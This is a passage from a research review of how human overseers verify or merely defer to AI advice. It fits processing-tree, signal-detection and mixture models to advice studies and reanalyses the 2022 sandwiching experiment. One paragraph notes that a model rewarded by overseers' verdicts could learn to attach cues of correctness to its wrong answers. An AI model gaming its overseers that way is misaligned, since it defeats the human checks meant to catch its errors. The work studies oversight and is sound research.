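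The equations also err in the opposite direction, classifying some behavior as checking when it isn't. Following any cue that tends to accompany right answers will raise Youden's index. For example, the AI in a version of the car study might be right 90% of the time when its two separate verdicts agree and 60% when they conflict, with equal numbers of each. A person who never looked at a car, but accepted the advice whenever the verdicts agreed and otherwise tossed a coin, would have an *R* of 80% and a *W* of 40%, giving an index of 0.20.

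Whether relying on a cue should count as verification depends on the purpose. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues that give evidence of a problem, so by that account a person who reads a reliable cue well is monitoring well. But such a cue is a fragile basis for training, because a model rewarded according to overseers' verdicts could learn to produce the cue with its wrong answers too. Testing the claim itself would still expose those answers.

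One way to tell verification from selective deference is to ask overseers what is wrong with an answer they reject. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with AI models as the overseers. The models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements, and 98% of their correct rejections named the broken requirement. A person who rejected an answer because it sounded hesitant would rarely be able to name the flaw. But an overseer could name it from prior knowledge without checking the answer, so the unaided condition is still necessary.

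### Questions that fool both the person and the AI

The three equations use a single *k*, which assumes that people know the answers to the same share of questions whether the AI is right or wrong. Human and AI errors overlap, so this assumption is false.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, show the overlap in ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They took cases in which one unaided person disagreed with the AI and measured how often a second unaided person sided with the AI. The second person agreed with the AI in 71% of the disputes where it was right, but opposed it in only 47% of those where it was wrong.

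In a made-up example, an AI is right on 70% of questions. People know the answers to half of those, but to only 10% of the questions it gets wrong. They successfully check 30% of the answers they don't know and defer on half of what remains. Their accuracy would be 69% unaided. With the AI's answers, it would be 91.25% when the AI is right and 52.75% when it is wrong. Because the questions people can answer overlap with those the AI gets right, solving the equations underestimates the checking rate *v* (0.10 instead of 0.30) and overestimates the deference rate *d* (0.69 instead of 0.50).

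Researchers can correct for this by calculating unaided accuracy separately for the questions the AI gets right (*U*ᵣ) and those it gets wrong (*U*𝓌). The ratio of aided to unaided errors is then:

(1 − *R*)/(1 − *U*ᵣ) = (1 − *v*)(1 − *d*)

(1 − *W*)/(1 − *U*𝓌) = (1 − *v*)(1 + *d*)

Half the sum of the two ratios is 1 − *v*, and their difference divided by their sum is *d*. In the example, the ratios are 0.35 and 1.05, so *v* = 0.30 and *d* = 0.50, which match the true values.

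The correction fails if people hold mistaken beliefs about the questions the AI gets wrong. Their unaided accuracy on those questions could fall below 50%, which guessing alone would not produce on a balanced set, and *k* would then be negative. A fifth branch for false beliefs would describe such people better but would need more data.

Assigning the AI's answer at random is a cleaner solution. If half the overseers see the right answer to a question and half see a wrong one, the right and wrong advice cover the same questions, and any difference in difficulty cancels out. In the car study, the AI's errors fell on 16 of the 64 listings, and people's accuracy varied a great deal from listing to listing, so some of the 0.12 could come from differences between the cars. The drawback is that assigned wrong answers may be easier or harder to catch than the mistakes a model makes by itself.

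### AI advice and "I don't know"

The tree also assumes that seeing the AI's answer does not affect people's own knowledge. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI that was almost always wrong.

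In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% with it. In a replication that used pre-recorded wrong answers, the rate fell from 44% to 3%. Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and charging them 10 cents for each wrong one did not remove the effect. In the experiment that reminded people of these stakes before every question, they declined 41% of questions without the AI and 8% with it. The pattern was similar when the AI's answer appeared without being requested.

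Among people with no money at stake, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it. The tree predicts part of this fall, because people who defer to a wrong answer give up their lucky guesses. But if people had known the same share of answers with and without the AI, that share could have been at most 9.2%, and the unaided group's other right answers would have been lucky guesses. Given how often that group declined to answer, about 29% of its guesses would have had to be right. That is a high rate for open questions about a character's hairstyle or vehicle, though less implausible for questions about colours. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people dropped answers they knew or could have worked out.

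If so, the *k* measured without the AI is too high for people who have seen its answer, and the estimate of *v* is too low. Suppose people know 30% of the answers alone but stick to only 20% once they see the AI's, and successfully check 20% of the rest. The equations then give a *v* of 0.09 instead of 0.20. The estimate of *d* is unaffected, because *k* cancels out of its formula.

Measuring confidence after people have seen the advice won't fix this. In the experiment that measured it, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it, so someone who has just accepted the AI's answer may look like someone who knew it. It would be better to record confidence before showing the advice and to offer "I don't know" in every condition, which requires another branch in the tree but makes the shift visible.

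These experiments can't supply values for the tree. The questions were open-ended, there was hardly any correct advice from which to estimate *R*, and the researchers did not record whether people looked anything up. The experiments also don't show how much less often people would decline if the AI were usually right.

### Testing the tree

The tree has three equations and three unknowns, so it reproduces any *U*, *R* and *W* perfectly, and a perfect fit is no evidence for it. The only possible warning sign in the numbers is an impossible estimate. If Youden's index is lower than 2*U* − 1, *v* is negative, which suggests overlapping errors or abandoned knowledge. If people reject right advice more often than they accept wrong advice, *d* is negative.

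One of the AI overseers in the experiments by Chen and colleagues comes close to the extreme. As the recommendations came with more detailed accounts of how the AI had supposedly checked them, this overseer's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. The models as a group still rejected nearly every flawed one. That makes *d* about −1, and the tree would need a branch for suspicion to describe this behavior.

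Researchers can make the fit informative by running several conditions and requiring some parameters to be equal across them. *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity* (2026) used such equality constraints in a memory experiment to make its tree identifiable and leave two degrees of freedom for a fit test. An oversight experiment could cross two levels of effort required to check with two stated levels of AI accuracy. This would yield four pairs of *R* and *W* plus one *U*, or nine percentages. A tree with one *k*, two values of *v* and two of *d* has five parameters, which leaves four degrees of freedom, so the model can fail the fit test.

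Such a design also allows a test of selective influence, the requirement that a manipulation aimed at one process change only the parameter that stands for it. *Further Validation of Measures of Target Detection and Stereotype Activation* describes such a test of a four-parameter tree for a stereotyping task. Varying how much the judged faces differed in apparent threat changed only the parameter for detecting that difference, and using more prototypical faces as the preceding cue changed only the parameter for stereotype activation. But some ambiguity remained about what those manipulations had affected, and further experiments followed.

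For overseers, a costlier check should lower only *v*, for example when people must search a long document instead of reading a marked passage. Telling people that the AI is more accurate, while leaving its answers unchanged, should raise only *d*. Each change would leave a distinct trace in the raw percentages. Take an overseer with *k* = 0.30, *v* = 0.40 and *d* = 0.60:

| Condition | *R* | *W* | Errors when AI is right | Errors when AI is wrong |
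|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 91.6% | 66.4% | 8.4% | 33.6% |
| Costlier check (*v* = 0.10) | 87.4% | 49.6% | 12.6% | 50.4% |
| Higher stated accuracy (*d* = 0.90) | 97.9% | 60.1% | 2.1% | 39.9% |

The more burdensome check multiplies both error rates by 1.5. The higher stated accuracy raises *R* by 6.3 points and lowers *W* by the same amount. In the car study, moving from the plainest display to the fullest produced something close to this second pattern. Mishra and colleagues calculated that people lost 0.88 points of correct rejection for each point of correct acceptance they gained. A uniform rise in following the AI would have lost them a full point.

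Real manipulations may change more than the parameter they target. Tests of selective influence on the diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for a decision, have had mixed results. Telling people to answer quickly should lower only the threshold, but *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* lists several studies in which it also changed how fast evidence built up. Telling an overseer that an AI is 95% accurate might likewise lower *v* as well as raise *d*, if the overseer stops bothering to check. The tree could still be right, but the manipulation would no longer be a clean test of it.

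A record of what people did would help distinguish a misspecified tree from a manipulation that changed more than it was meant to. *Generalized processing tree models* (Heck, Erdfelder and Kieslich, 2018) extends these trees to use response times and process-tracing measures alongside response counts. If a higher stated accuracy lowered the estimate of *v*, and people also opened the source less often and answered faster, the most likely explanation would be that they were checking less.

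## Mixture models and other rivals fitted to AI advice

A finite mixture model treats data as a blend of a fixed number of strategies and estimates the share of each. If strategy *j* produces an observation *x* with probability *f*ⱼ(*x*), and a share πⱼ of the data comes from that strategy, the overall probability of *x* is:

*p*(*x*) = π₁*f*₁(*x*) + π₂*f*₂(*x*) + … + πₘ*f*ₘ(*x*)

The *m* shares add up to 1. The overseer tree is one such mixture, with knowing, checking, deferring and guessing as its strategies. Researchers who study AI advice have mostly fitted other models, some that mix different strategies and some that have no separate strategies.

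### Some people always, or everyone sometimes

Suppose a group of overseers accepts half of an AI's wrong answers. Perhaps half the group accepts everything and the other half accepts nothing, which is a mixture over people. Or perhaps everyone accepts a random half of the answers, which is a mixture over trials. The average is 50% either way, but the two predict different patterns when each person judges two wrong answers:

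| Mixture | Accept both | Accept one | Accept neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over people | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Over trials | 25% | 50% | 25% |

A researcher therefore needs at least two responses from each person, and a record of which responses came from the same person. For a mixture over people, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of one person's responses under each strategy and then takes a weighted average of the products: π₁*f*₁(*x*₁)*f*₁(*x*₂) + π₂*f*₂(*x*₁)*f*₂(*x*₂). For a mixture over trials, the researcher first takes the weighted average for each response separately and then multiplies the averages.

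The difference matters in practice because an organisation can screen out a few people who always defer, but replacing overseers won't help if everyone defers half the time.

Neither mixture has to include checking. A model can capture checking only if its predictions depend on whether the answer under review is correct. Several of the models fitted to advice data lack this dependence, so they can describe how much weight people give to advice but not whether people tested it.

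### Averaging or copying

When answers lie on a scale, researchers often calculate the weight of advice. This is the distance a person's answer moves after they see the advice, divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) notes that studies typically find a mean of about 0.3. People could produce that mean by moving 30% of the way every time, or by copying the advice on 30% of trials and ignoring it on the rest.

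Love and colleagues had 89 people estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a display, see a machine's recommendation, answer again and then learn the correct answer. The recommendations were within 1.5 percentage points of the truth, except in a 20-trial phase when they could be up to 10 points off. The mean weight of advice fell from 0.57 to 0.32 in that phase and recovered only to 0.46 afterwards.

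The researchers plotted everyone's responses together after the usual step of recoding values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1. The plot had peaks at 0 and 1, which suggested that people were either ignoring the advice or copying it. The recoding changed 26% of the responses, and the peaks vanished without it. Many of the extreme values probably came from imprecise mouse movements when the advice was close to the person's first answer.

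Love and colleagues then fitted three models to each person separately. In the linear model, people move a constant fraction of the way to the advice. In the other two, when the advice is distant, they move either a larger fraction of the way because they doubt themselves or a smaller fraction because they doubt the machine. The linear model fitted best for 36 people in both the first and last phases, and for 77 in at least one of them. Love and colleagues conclude that averaging was the most common response.

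This is weaker evidence against copying than it seems. The linear model also fits someone who adopts every recommendation, since the constant fraction can be 1. The formal comparison did not include a mixture of copying and ignoring, so the evidence against that mixture comes only from the plots. The linear model also doesn't seem to identify a stable type of person. It fit 63 people best in the first phase and 50 in the last. About 35 people would be in both groups by chance, which is almost exactly the number who were.

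Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, propose a two-stage model in which people first decide whether to use the advice at all (activation) and then how far to move towards it (integration). This amounts to a mixture over trials, in which some answers stay the same and the rest shift by varying amounts.

In their main experiments, 436 Americans answered 32 two-option questions on one of four subjects: art periods, cities, sarcasm or incomes. They marked their confidence on a slider, saw advice and answered again. The advice was always the averaged answers of about 50 earlier participants, with some random shifts, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from people. They counted anyone who moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its width as activated.

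Activation rates ranged from 34% to 54.5%. Labelling the advice as AI raised them by about six points for art, cities and incomes, and lowered them by about six for sarcasm, the one subject on which participants expected people to do better than an AI. Vodrahalli and colleagues found no significant difference in how participants who changed their answers used advice labelled as AI and advice labelled as human.

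People were also less likely to move when they were confident in their first answer. Each one-standard-deviation increase in confidence multiplied the odds of activation by about 0.56. This fits selective deference, in which people keep the answers they think they know. But part of the effect may be mechanical, because someone who is already almost certain has little room to move further when the advice agrees.

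The researchers repeated the test with 37 dermatologists, who decided from a photograph whether to biopsy a skin lesion. The AI advice came from a real model that was 83% accurate. It raised the dermatologists' accuracy from 67.6% to 74.0%, and they moved the slider on about 30% of trials. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to use the advice, but experience had no detectable effect on how far they moved the slider. These results don't show whether anyone checked the advice, because a dermatologist who re-examined the photograph and decided the AI was right counts as activated, as does one who accepted the advice without checking.

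In another experiment, Vodrahalli and colleagues told people that the art advice was 65%, 80% or 95% accurate without changing the advice. In the 95% group, the confidence of the advice no longer had a significant effect on activation. People may pay less attention to individual recommendations when they think the source is reliable, although the estimated effects in the three groups (0.20, 0.16 and 0.09) are not far apart.

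### Reliance that changes with experience

A hidden Markov model assumes that each person is in one of several unobserved states and may switch states from one question to the next, so it allows for people who defer for a while and then stop. It becomes a mixture over people if nobody switches, and a mixture over trials if the next state doesn't depend on the current one.

*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) fitted one to data from 245 online workers. Each worker saw 20 profiles and decided whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year, with a recommendation from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20. Workers learned the correct answer after every decision. They earned 10 points for each right decision and lost either 5 or 20 points for each wrong one, depending on their group.

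The model consists of a person's starting state, the probability of moving between states, and the probability of accepting the recommendation in each state. Three states gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. The model predicted individual decisions better than all five alternatives, including one in which people weigh the expected gains and losses from accepting.

Feedback had a large effect. When people in the state with the highest acceptance rate accepted a recommendation, they were about 15 percentage points more likely to stay in that state if the recommendation proved right than if it proved wrong. Raising the penalty for mistakes made people slightly less likely to leave their current state.

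Li and colleagues call the states low, medium and high trust, but they assigned these names by ranking the states by how often people accepted the AI's recommendation. The workers gave no answers of their own before seeing the recommendations, so agreement counted as acceptance, and someone who kept reaching the same answers as the AI independently would look like someone who trusted it. The workers also received immediate feedback, which limits how well the results apply to scalable oversight, where often nobody can tell the overseer which answers were right. Li and colleagues caution that the model may not carry over to settings without such feedback.

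Pereg, Hertz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes in human advice-taking*, measured how often people agree with an adviser when they haven't seen the advice. On each trial, 153 people chose between two cards, which paid $1 or nothing with probabilities they had to learn. A computer-generated "teacher" picked a card on every trial, but participants saw its choice on only 60% of them. They chose the same card as the teacher 48% of the time when its choice was hidden and 66% when it was visible, so seeing the advice raised agreement by 18 percentage points.

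Their model separates informed advice-taking, which depends on how well following the teacher has paid off, from non-informed advice-taking, a constant preference for whatever the teacher recommends. The value of the recommended card is:

ω × (value learned from playing the card) + (1 − ω) × (value learned from following the teacher) + φ

After each win (1) or loss (0), the learned values move part of the way towards the outcome. The weight ω was about 0.70, and the constant preference φ was about 0.2.

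For example, suppose someone values the recommended card at 0.4 and the other card at 0.6, and has learned a value of 0.6 for following the teacher and 0.4 for going against it. Without φ, the recommended card is worth 0.46 and the other 0.54, so the person still leans slightly towards the other card, based on their own experience. Adding φ raises the recommended card to 0.66, so the person will now probably follow the teacher, even though the teacher's record alone would not have changed their mind.

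This combined model predicted choices much better than models with only one kind of advice-taking. People also followed a new teacher's first visible recommendation, before the teacher had any record. The effect of seeing that advice was 0.64 in the data but 0.20 in data simulated from the model's constant preference, so the preference may be stronger at first than the model allows. The effect was smaller when Pereg and colleagues replaced the teacher with a lottery wheel.

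For an overseer, non-informed advice-taking would be plain deference, and informed advice-taking would be deference justified by a track record. Neither involves testing the current recommendation, and with a card there is nothing to test.

### What response times add

Evidence accumulation models are fitted to people's response times as well as their choices. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) explain one such model, the linear ballistic accumulator, in detail in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*. In this model, each possible answer has its own running total of evidence. The totals start at random points and rise at rates that vary from trial to trial, and the first to reach its threshold determines the answer.

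Advice can act on this race in two ways. Excitation speeds up the total for the recommended answer, and inhibition slows down the total for the other one. Either can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so choices alone would not distinguish them, but the response times differ. Suppose that both totals start at zero and need 3 units to win, and that the right answer gains 2 units a second and the wrong one 1.5. Unaided, the person answers correctly after 1.5 seconds. If wrong advice adds 0.7 to the wrong answer's rate, that answer wins after 1.4 seconds. If the advice instead takes 0.6 from the right answer's rate, the wrong answer wins after 2 seconds.

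In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) applied the model to a simulated air traffic control task. Participants decided whether pairs of aircraft were on course to come too close, either unaided or with an automated aid that was 75% or 95% reliable. In the version published in 2023, the researchers report that people used the 75% aid mainly as an advisor, and its recommendations had little direct effect on the evidence for its answer. With the 95% aid, people accumulated evidence directly from its recommendations, and those who did so more also reported trusting the aid more. The 2026 guide similarly summarises research with this model as showing that people rely largely on inhibition when an aid is no better than they are, and begin to show excitation when it is more reliable.

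So people began to treat the better aid's recommendation as evidence in its own right, rather than simply giving it more of the same weight. This is close to deference, and it somewhat supports the worry that overseers will check less as AI improves.

The truth does affect this model's predictions, because the right answer normally gains evidence faster. People who gave the right answer despite wrong advice took longer than they did on matching trials without an aid, but this delay could reflect either checking or inhibition. The model takes the rates from the unaided condition and adds or subtracts the effects of advice, which assumes that people examine the aircraft the same way with or without an aid. If a recommendation prompted someone to look again, the model would count this as excitation or inhibition.

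Other versions of the model could also represent deference as a bias in the starting point. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* describes how a preference for one outcome can give it a head start before any evidence arrives. All these models are better suited to quick decisions than to an overseer's long reading of an argument.

### Discrimination and readiness to accept

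Signal detection theory does without separate knowing, checking and deferring. It assumes that each piece of advice seems correct to some degree, that right advice seems more correct on average, and that people accept whatever exceeds a personal cut-off. If *H* is the share of right advice that people accept and *F* the share of wrong advice they accept, then:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

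Here *z* converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. *d′* measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and is zero if they can't. It is unrelated to the deference parameter *d* in the tree. *c* measures their bias towards accepting or rejecting advice, and is negative when they lean towards accepting and positive when they lean towards rejecting.

Berger and colleagues calculated both for ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments. They counted only cases where the person's initial answer differed from the AI's, so *H* and 1 − *F* are not the same as *R* and *W*, which cover all questions. In these cases, people adopted on average 34% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice. As an illustration, these averages give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of 0.63, meaning that people discriminated poorly and were reluctant to change their minds.

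The remedy depends on whether the larger problem is how much advice people accept or how well they tell good advice from bad. In a dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people only 51%, so simply accepting more advice would have helped a great deal. In a dataset on the sentiment of book reviews, people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%, so only much better discrimination would have made a large difference. Explaining the AI's answers had no consistent effect on either acceptance or discrimination.

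Berger and colleagues compared advice with tie-breaking, in which a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's advice, settles each disagreement between the first person and the AI. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. These rates give a *d′* of 0.48, only slightly higher than the 0.43 for people who saw the advice, but a *c* of −0.31, compared with their 0.63. On this rough calculation, tie-breaking did better mainly because the second person was much more willing to side with the AI. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the people who received advice had already committed to a different answer. But if they were testing the advice, the testing did not help them discriminate better than someone who had never seen it.

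Signal detection also helps avoid misreading raw counts of overrides. In the used-car study, Mishra and colleagues found that people overrode right advice more than twice as many times as wrong advice, but there was three times as much right advice, so they overrode a smaller share of it. Applying the formulas to the study's *R* and *W* gives a *d′* of 0.31 with the plainest display and 0.38 with the fullest, while *c* falls from −0.31 to −0.56. As with the tree, the conclusion is that the fuller display mostly made people readier to accept advice.

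### Why one pair of percentages cannot choose between the models

Each account fits two quantities to two percentages, *R* and *W*. The tree estimates Youden's index and *d*, and signal detection estimates *d′* and *c*. Both therefore reproduce the data exactly, so these data can't rule out either one. Their predictions differ only when people become more or less ready to accept advice while their ability to tell right from wrong stays the same.

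*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) is an unusually suitable starting point because its experiment avoids the overlap between human and AI errors that distorts estimates from most studies. In the experiment, 131 people sorted 216 images into two categories, such as real photographs and AI-generated ones. At least a day later, they sorted the same images again with advice from a simulated AI, whose errors the researchers assigned at random. Their unaided answers had been correct for 66.4% of the images that later came with right advice and 66.8% of those that came with wrong advice. People accepted 85.5% of the right advice and rejected 54.8% of the wrong advice.

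These figures give a Youden's index of 0.40 and a *d′* of 1.18. Now suppose people became readier to accept the AI's advice, but no better or worse at judging it. The two models predict:

| Right advice accepted (*R*) | Wrong advice rejected (*W*), tree | Wrong advice rejected (*W*), signal detection |
|---|---|---|
| 85.5% | 55% | 55% |
| 90% | 50% | 46% |
| 95% | 45% | 32% |
| 98% | 42% | 19% |

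In the tree model, someone who knows the answer or has successfully checked it doesn't give way, so *W* can never fall below 40%. In signal detection, every rejection depends on a cut-off, and a sufficiently trusting person would accept almost anything. If the tree model is right, overseers who come to trust a very accurate AI will still catch the errors they know about or successfully check, but if signal detection is right, their growing trust could eliminate most of the protection they provide.

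A second condition with a different readiness to accept would test this, and several would show more fully how *H* changes with *F*. Researchers could change the stated accuracy of the AI, or penalise wrongly accepting an answer more heavily than wrongly rejecting one. Plotting *H* against *F* should give a straight line if the tree model is right and a curve if signal detection is. Peters and Scharlau told half their participants to be sceptical of the AI, but overall acceptance hardly changed (76.8%, compared with 77.8% for the others), so their experiment doesn't provide a distinct second point on the plot.

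Confidence ratings could supply more points from a single condition. Suppose people accept or reject each answer and rate their certainty from 1 to 7. This gives 14 ordered responses, from the most certain rejection to the most certain acceptance. The researcher can place a cut-off between any two neighbouring responses and treat everything above it as acceptance, which produces 13 pairs of *H* and *F*. Peters and Scharlau recorded certainty in this way on every trial, for a different purpose, so their data could support such a test.

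Ratings are a weaker test than real changes in readiness, though, because the tree model predicts a straight line only with an extra assumption about how people use the scale. If people who know an answer sometimes say they are only fairly sure, the tree model can also produce a curve. Changing the incentives avoids this problem, but it may also change how hard people check, and then neither model's prediction applies.

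Asking people how confident they are before they see advice also shows whether they defer mainly when unsure. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* did this in a task about the direction of moving dots. Participants gave an estimate and the probability that it was right, saw an artificial adviser's estimate and confidence, and then revised their own. This let the researchers compare each revision with the best use of all the information the participant had.

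Youden's index would still combine knowing and checking even if the evidence for the tree were decisive. In Peters and Scharlau's data, *k* estimated from the unaided answers is about 0.33, which leaves a *v* of about 0.1. The advice came without explanation, so that 0.1 may reflect only practice and a second look at the image. The estimate is also rough because about two-thirds of the wrong advice came during a phase when the simulated AI was deliberately less accurate, and people may have behaved differently then.

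### Measuring lost performance

Guo and colleagues separate the cost of following the AI too often or too seldom from the cost of following it on the wrong questions, without assuming anything about mental steps. Their calculation uses four scores:

- The baseline is the score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal chooser, who picks the better of the two answers on every question.
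- The constrained benchmark is the score of an ideal chooser who must follow the AI as often as the person did when the two answers differed.
- The actual score is what the person achieved with the AI.

Reliance loss is the benchmark minus the constrained benchmark, and discrimination loss is the constrained benchmark minus the actual score. Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline to express each loss as a share of the possible improvement.

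The method changed the interpretation of an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suggested that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on it more than the ideal chooser would, but this lowered their performance only slightly, and most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In the experiment on hotel reviews, they found that the AI was so much more accurate than people that even an ideal chooser would gain little from human answers, which left the experiment little chance of showing people improving on the AI.

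Discrimination loss sounds like a measure of failure to check, but it can be zero for someone who never checks. Recall the imaginary selective deferrer and checker, who both score 79% with a 70% accurate AI. Guo and colleagues' main calculations in effect give the ideal chooser the benefit of hindsight. Applying the same approach to these two people gives:

| Overseer | Benchmark | Constrained benchmark | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
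|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective deferrer | 89.5% | 79% | 79% | 54% | 0% |
| Checker | 85% | 85% | 79% | 0% | 40% |

The selective deferrer follows the AI on 35 of the 44 questions where their answers differ. The AI is right on only 24.5 of those, so even an ideal chooser who had to follow it 35 times would make 10.5 mistakes, the same number as the selective deferrer. All of the selective deferrer's loss therefore counts as excessive reliance. The checker follows the AI on 35 of 50 disagreements, as often as the ideal chooser would, but sometimes follows it when it is wrong.

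A researcher who used discrimination loss to find careful overseers would therefore choose the person who tested nothing. The measure is still useful for its original purpose of showing where a human–AI pair loses accuracy. To use it as evidence about checking, a researcher would also need to know which first answers came from knowledge and which were guesses, and would need a record of what people examined before they decided.

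## The 2022 question-answering experiment and its reanalysis

Sandwiching was still an untested proposal when Bowman and colleagues ran their experiment in 2022. Participants who could chat with an unreliable model answered more questions correctly than the model did or than they did alone. Whether this counts as successful oversight depends on where the extra correct answers came from.

### The experiment

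The researchers hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and split them into two groups of five. One group answered four-option questions from MMLU, a benchmark drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other answered four-option questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark with texts of about 5,000 words. Each text takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question, so they needed the model to find the relevant parts.

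The model was a 52-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful. Participants wrote their own messages to it, because the interface did not pass on the question or the options. They could also reset the conversation, which stopped the model from defending its earlier mistakes. They learned the correct answer after each question.

Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. In each group, one person did far better unaided than the rest (84% against an average of 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY). Bowman and colleagues left these two out because sandwiching requires participants who lack something the model can provide. The human results therefore come from four people per task.

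| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

For the third row, the model reasoned through each question 20 times, and a second model trained on human preferences picked the best attempt. People using the model still scored about 10 points higher than this version on both tasks.

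Bowman and colleagues attribute part of the success to how participants questioned the model. On MMLU, people learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before an answer, asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, and reset the conversation between attempts. One participant described this as a way to "cross-examine the assistant's answers".

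Two randomly chosen MMLU transcripts in the paper show how hard it is to tell what such questioning achieved. In one, a participant had to classify a restriction in a property deed. They sent eight messages and reset the conversation twice, asking what each of the four legal terms meant before asking the whole question again. But the model's first reply had already called the restriction a restrictive covenant, another name for the right answer. In the other, a participant asked the same question about the sociologist Max Weber three times, adding the options only on the last attempt, and chose the option the model picked. The participant may have been testing the model's consistency or just trying to get an answer that matched one of the options.

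Participants also missed many errors. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the group's combined vote had the highest possible confidence, but it was wrong on 19% of them. Those questions, about 16 in number, were most of the 22 that the vote got wrong. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes accepted plausible false claims, and don't consider the method reliable enough for high-stakes use.

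### Longer conversations, fewer right answers

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts from the original researchers, along with those from an unpublished replication. They counted how many messages people sent before answering each question.

| | Before right answers | Before wrong answers | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 | .013 |
| MMLU, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 | < .001 |
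| QuALITY, original | 4.53 | 4.54 | .968 |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 | .159 |

On MMLU, each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer in the original data and 15% lower odds in the replication. People were also less accurate when they sent more than one message (*p* = .042 and .012) and when they reset the conversation (*p* = .039 and .023). Recchia and colleagues add in the later conference version of their paper that people were most accurate when they sent no messages, and that the replication used a stronger model.

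Recchia and colleagues suggest that selective deference may explain some of the improvement on MMLU. People who knew an answer would give it without much discussion, and people who didn't would ask the model and adopt its mistakes. If cross-examination caused the gains, one might expect more cross-examination to go with more right answers.

The original MMLU result is weaker than its *p*-value of .013 suggests, because the tests treat about 400 answers as independent when they came from four people answering the same 100 questions. If this dependence made the standard error 28% larger than reported, the *p*-value would rise above .05. The replication result is much safer, because it would remain significant even if its standard error doubled.

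### Hard questions can produce the same pattern

Even a reliable correlation between longer conversations and wrong answers would not show which strategy people used, because hard questions can cause both. Suppose someone never knows an answer in advance and cross-examines the model every time. On the easy half of the questions, they send three messages and are right 90% of the time. On the hard half, they send six messages and are right 60% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 75%, and they send an average of 4.2 messages before right answers and 5.4 before wrong ones. These made-up numbers are close to the original MMLU results, even though the person never defers to the model. The extra messages might even be helping, if the person would have scored only 40% on the hard questions without them.

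Strict selective deference, however, doesn't predict long conversations. Someone who only wants an answer to copy needs one message, or perhaps a few if the first reply is unclear. In the original data, participants sent an average of more than four messages before answering correctly, so many of them were doing more than asking once and copying. But the Weber transcript shows that extra messages aren't always tests.

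Hard questions can also shorten conversations. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer MMLU questions with a chatbot's help. In their pilots, most people found college mathematics so hard that they tended to accept the model's first answer without much interaction. In a dataset full of such questions, blind deference would appear as short conversations with many errors, the reverse of the pattern Recchia and colleagues found.

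The quality of the model's replies matters too. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed Chang and colleagues' conversations and found that when different people asked about the same question, the conversations with more turns had lower-rated AI replies, after adjusting for prompt length and several other features. The question's difficulty can't explain this, since the question was the same. People may keep asking because the replies are poor, as an alert overseer should, and still end up with the wrong answer.

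### Could selective deference account for the whole gain?

The published averages allow a rough test. With four options, someone who knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 alone. An unaided score of 57.2% on MMLU therefore implies that *k* is about 0.43, and 48.6% on QuALITY implies about 0.31. If people's knowledge is independent of the model's errors, selective deference should then give these scores:

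| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the model's direct answers | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Copying its best-of-20 answers | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| Actual score with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

So selective deference could in principle have produced the entire MMLU gain, without anyone testing a claim. But the close match is partly luck, since the unaided scores come from only 100 questions per task and could easily be off by 5 points or more. People may also have ruled out some options without knowing the answer, which the calculation counts as a mixture of knowing and guessing.

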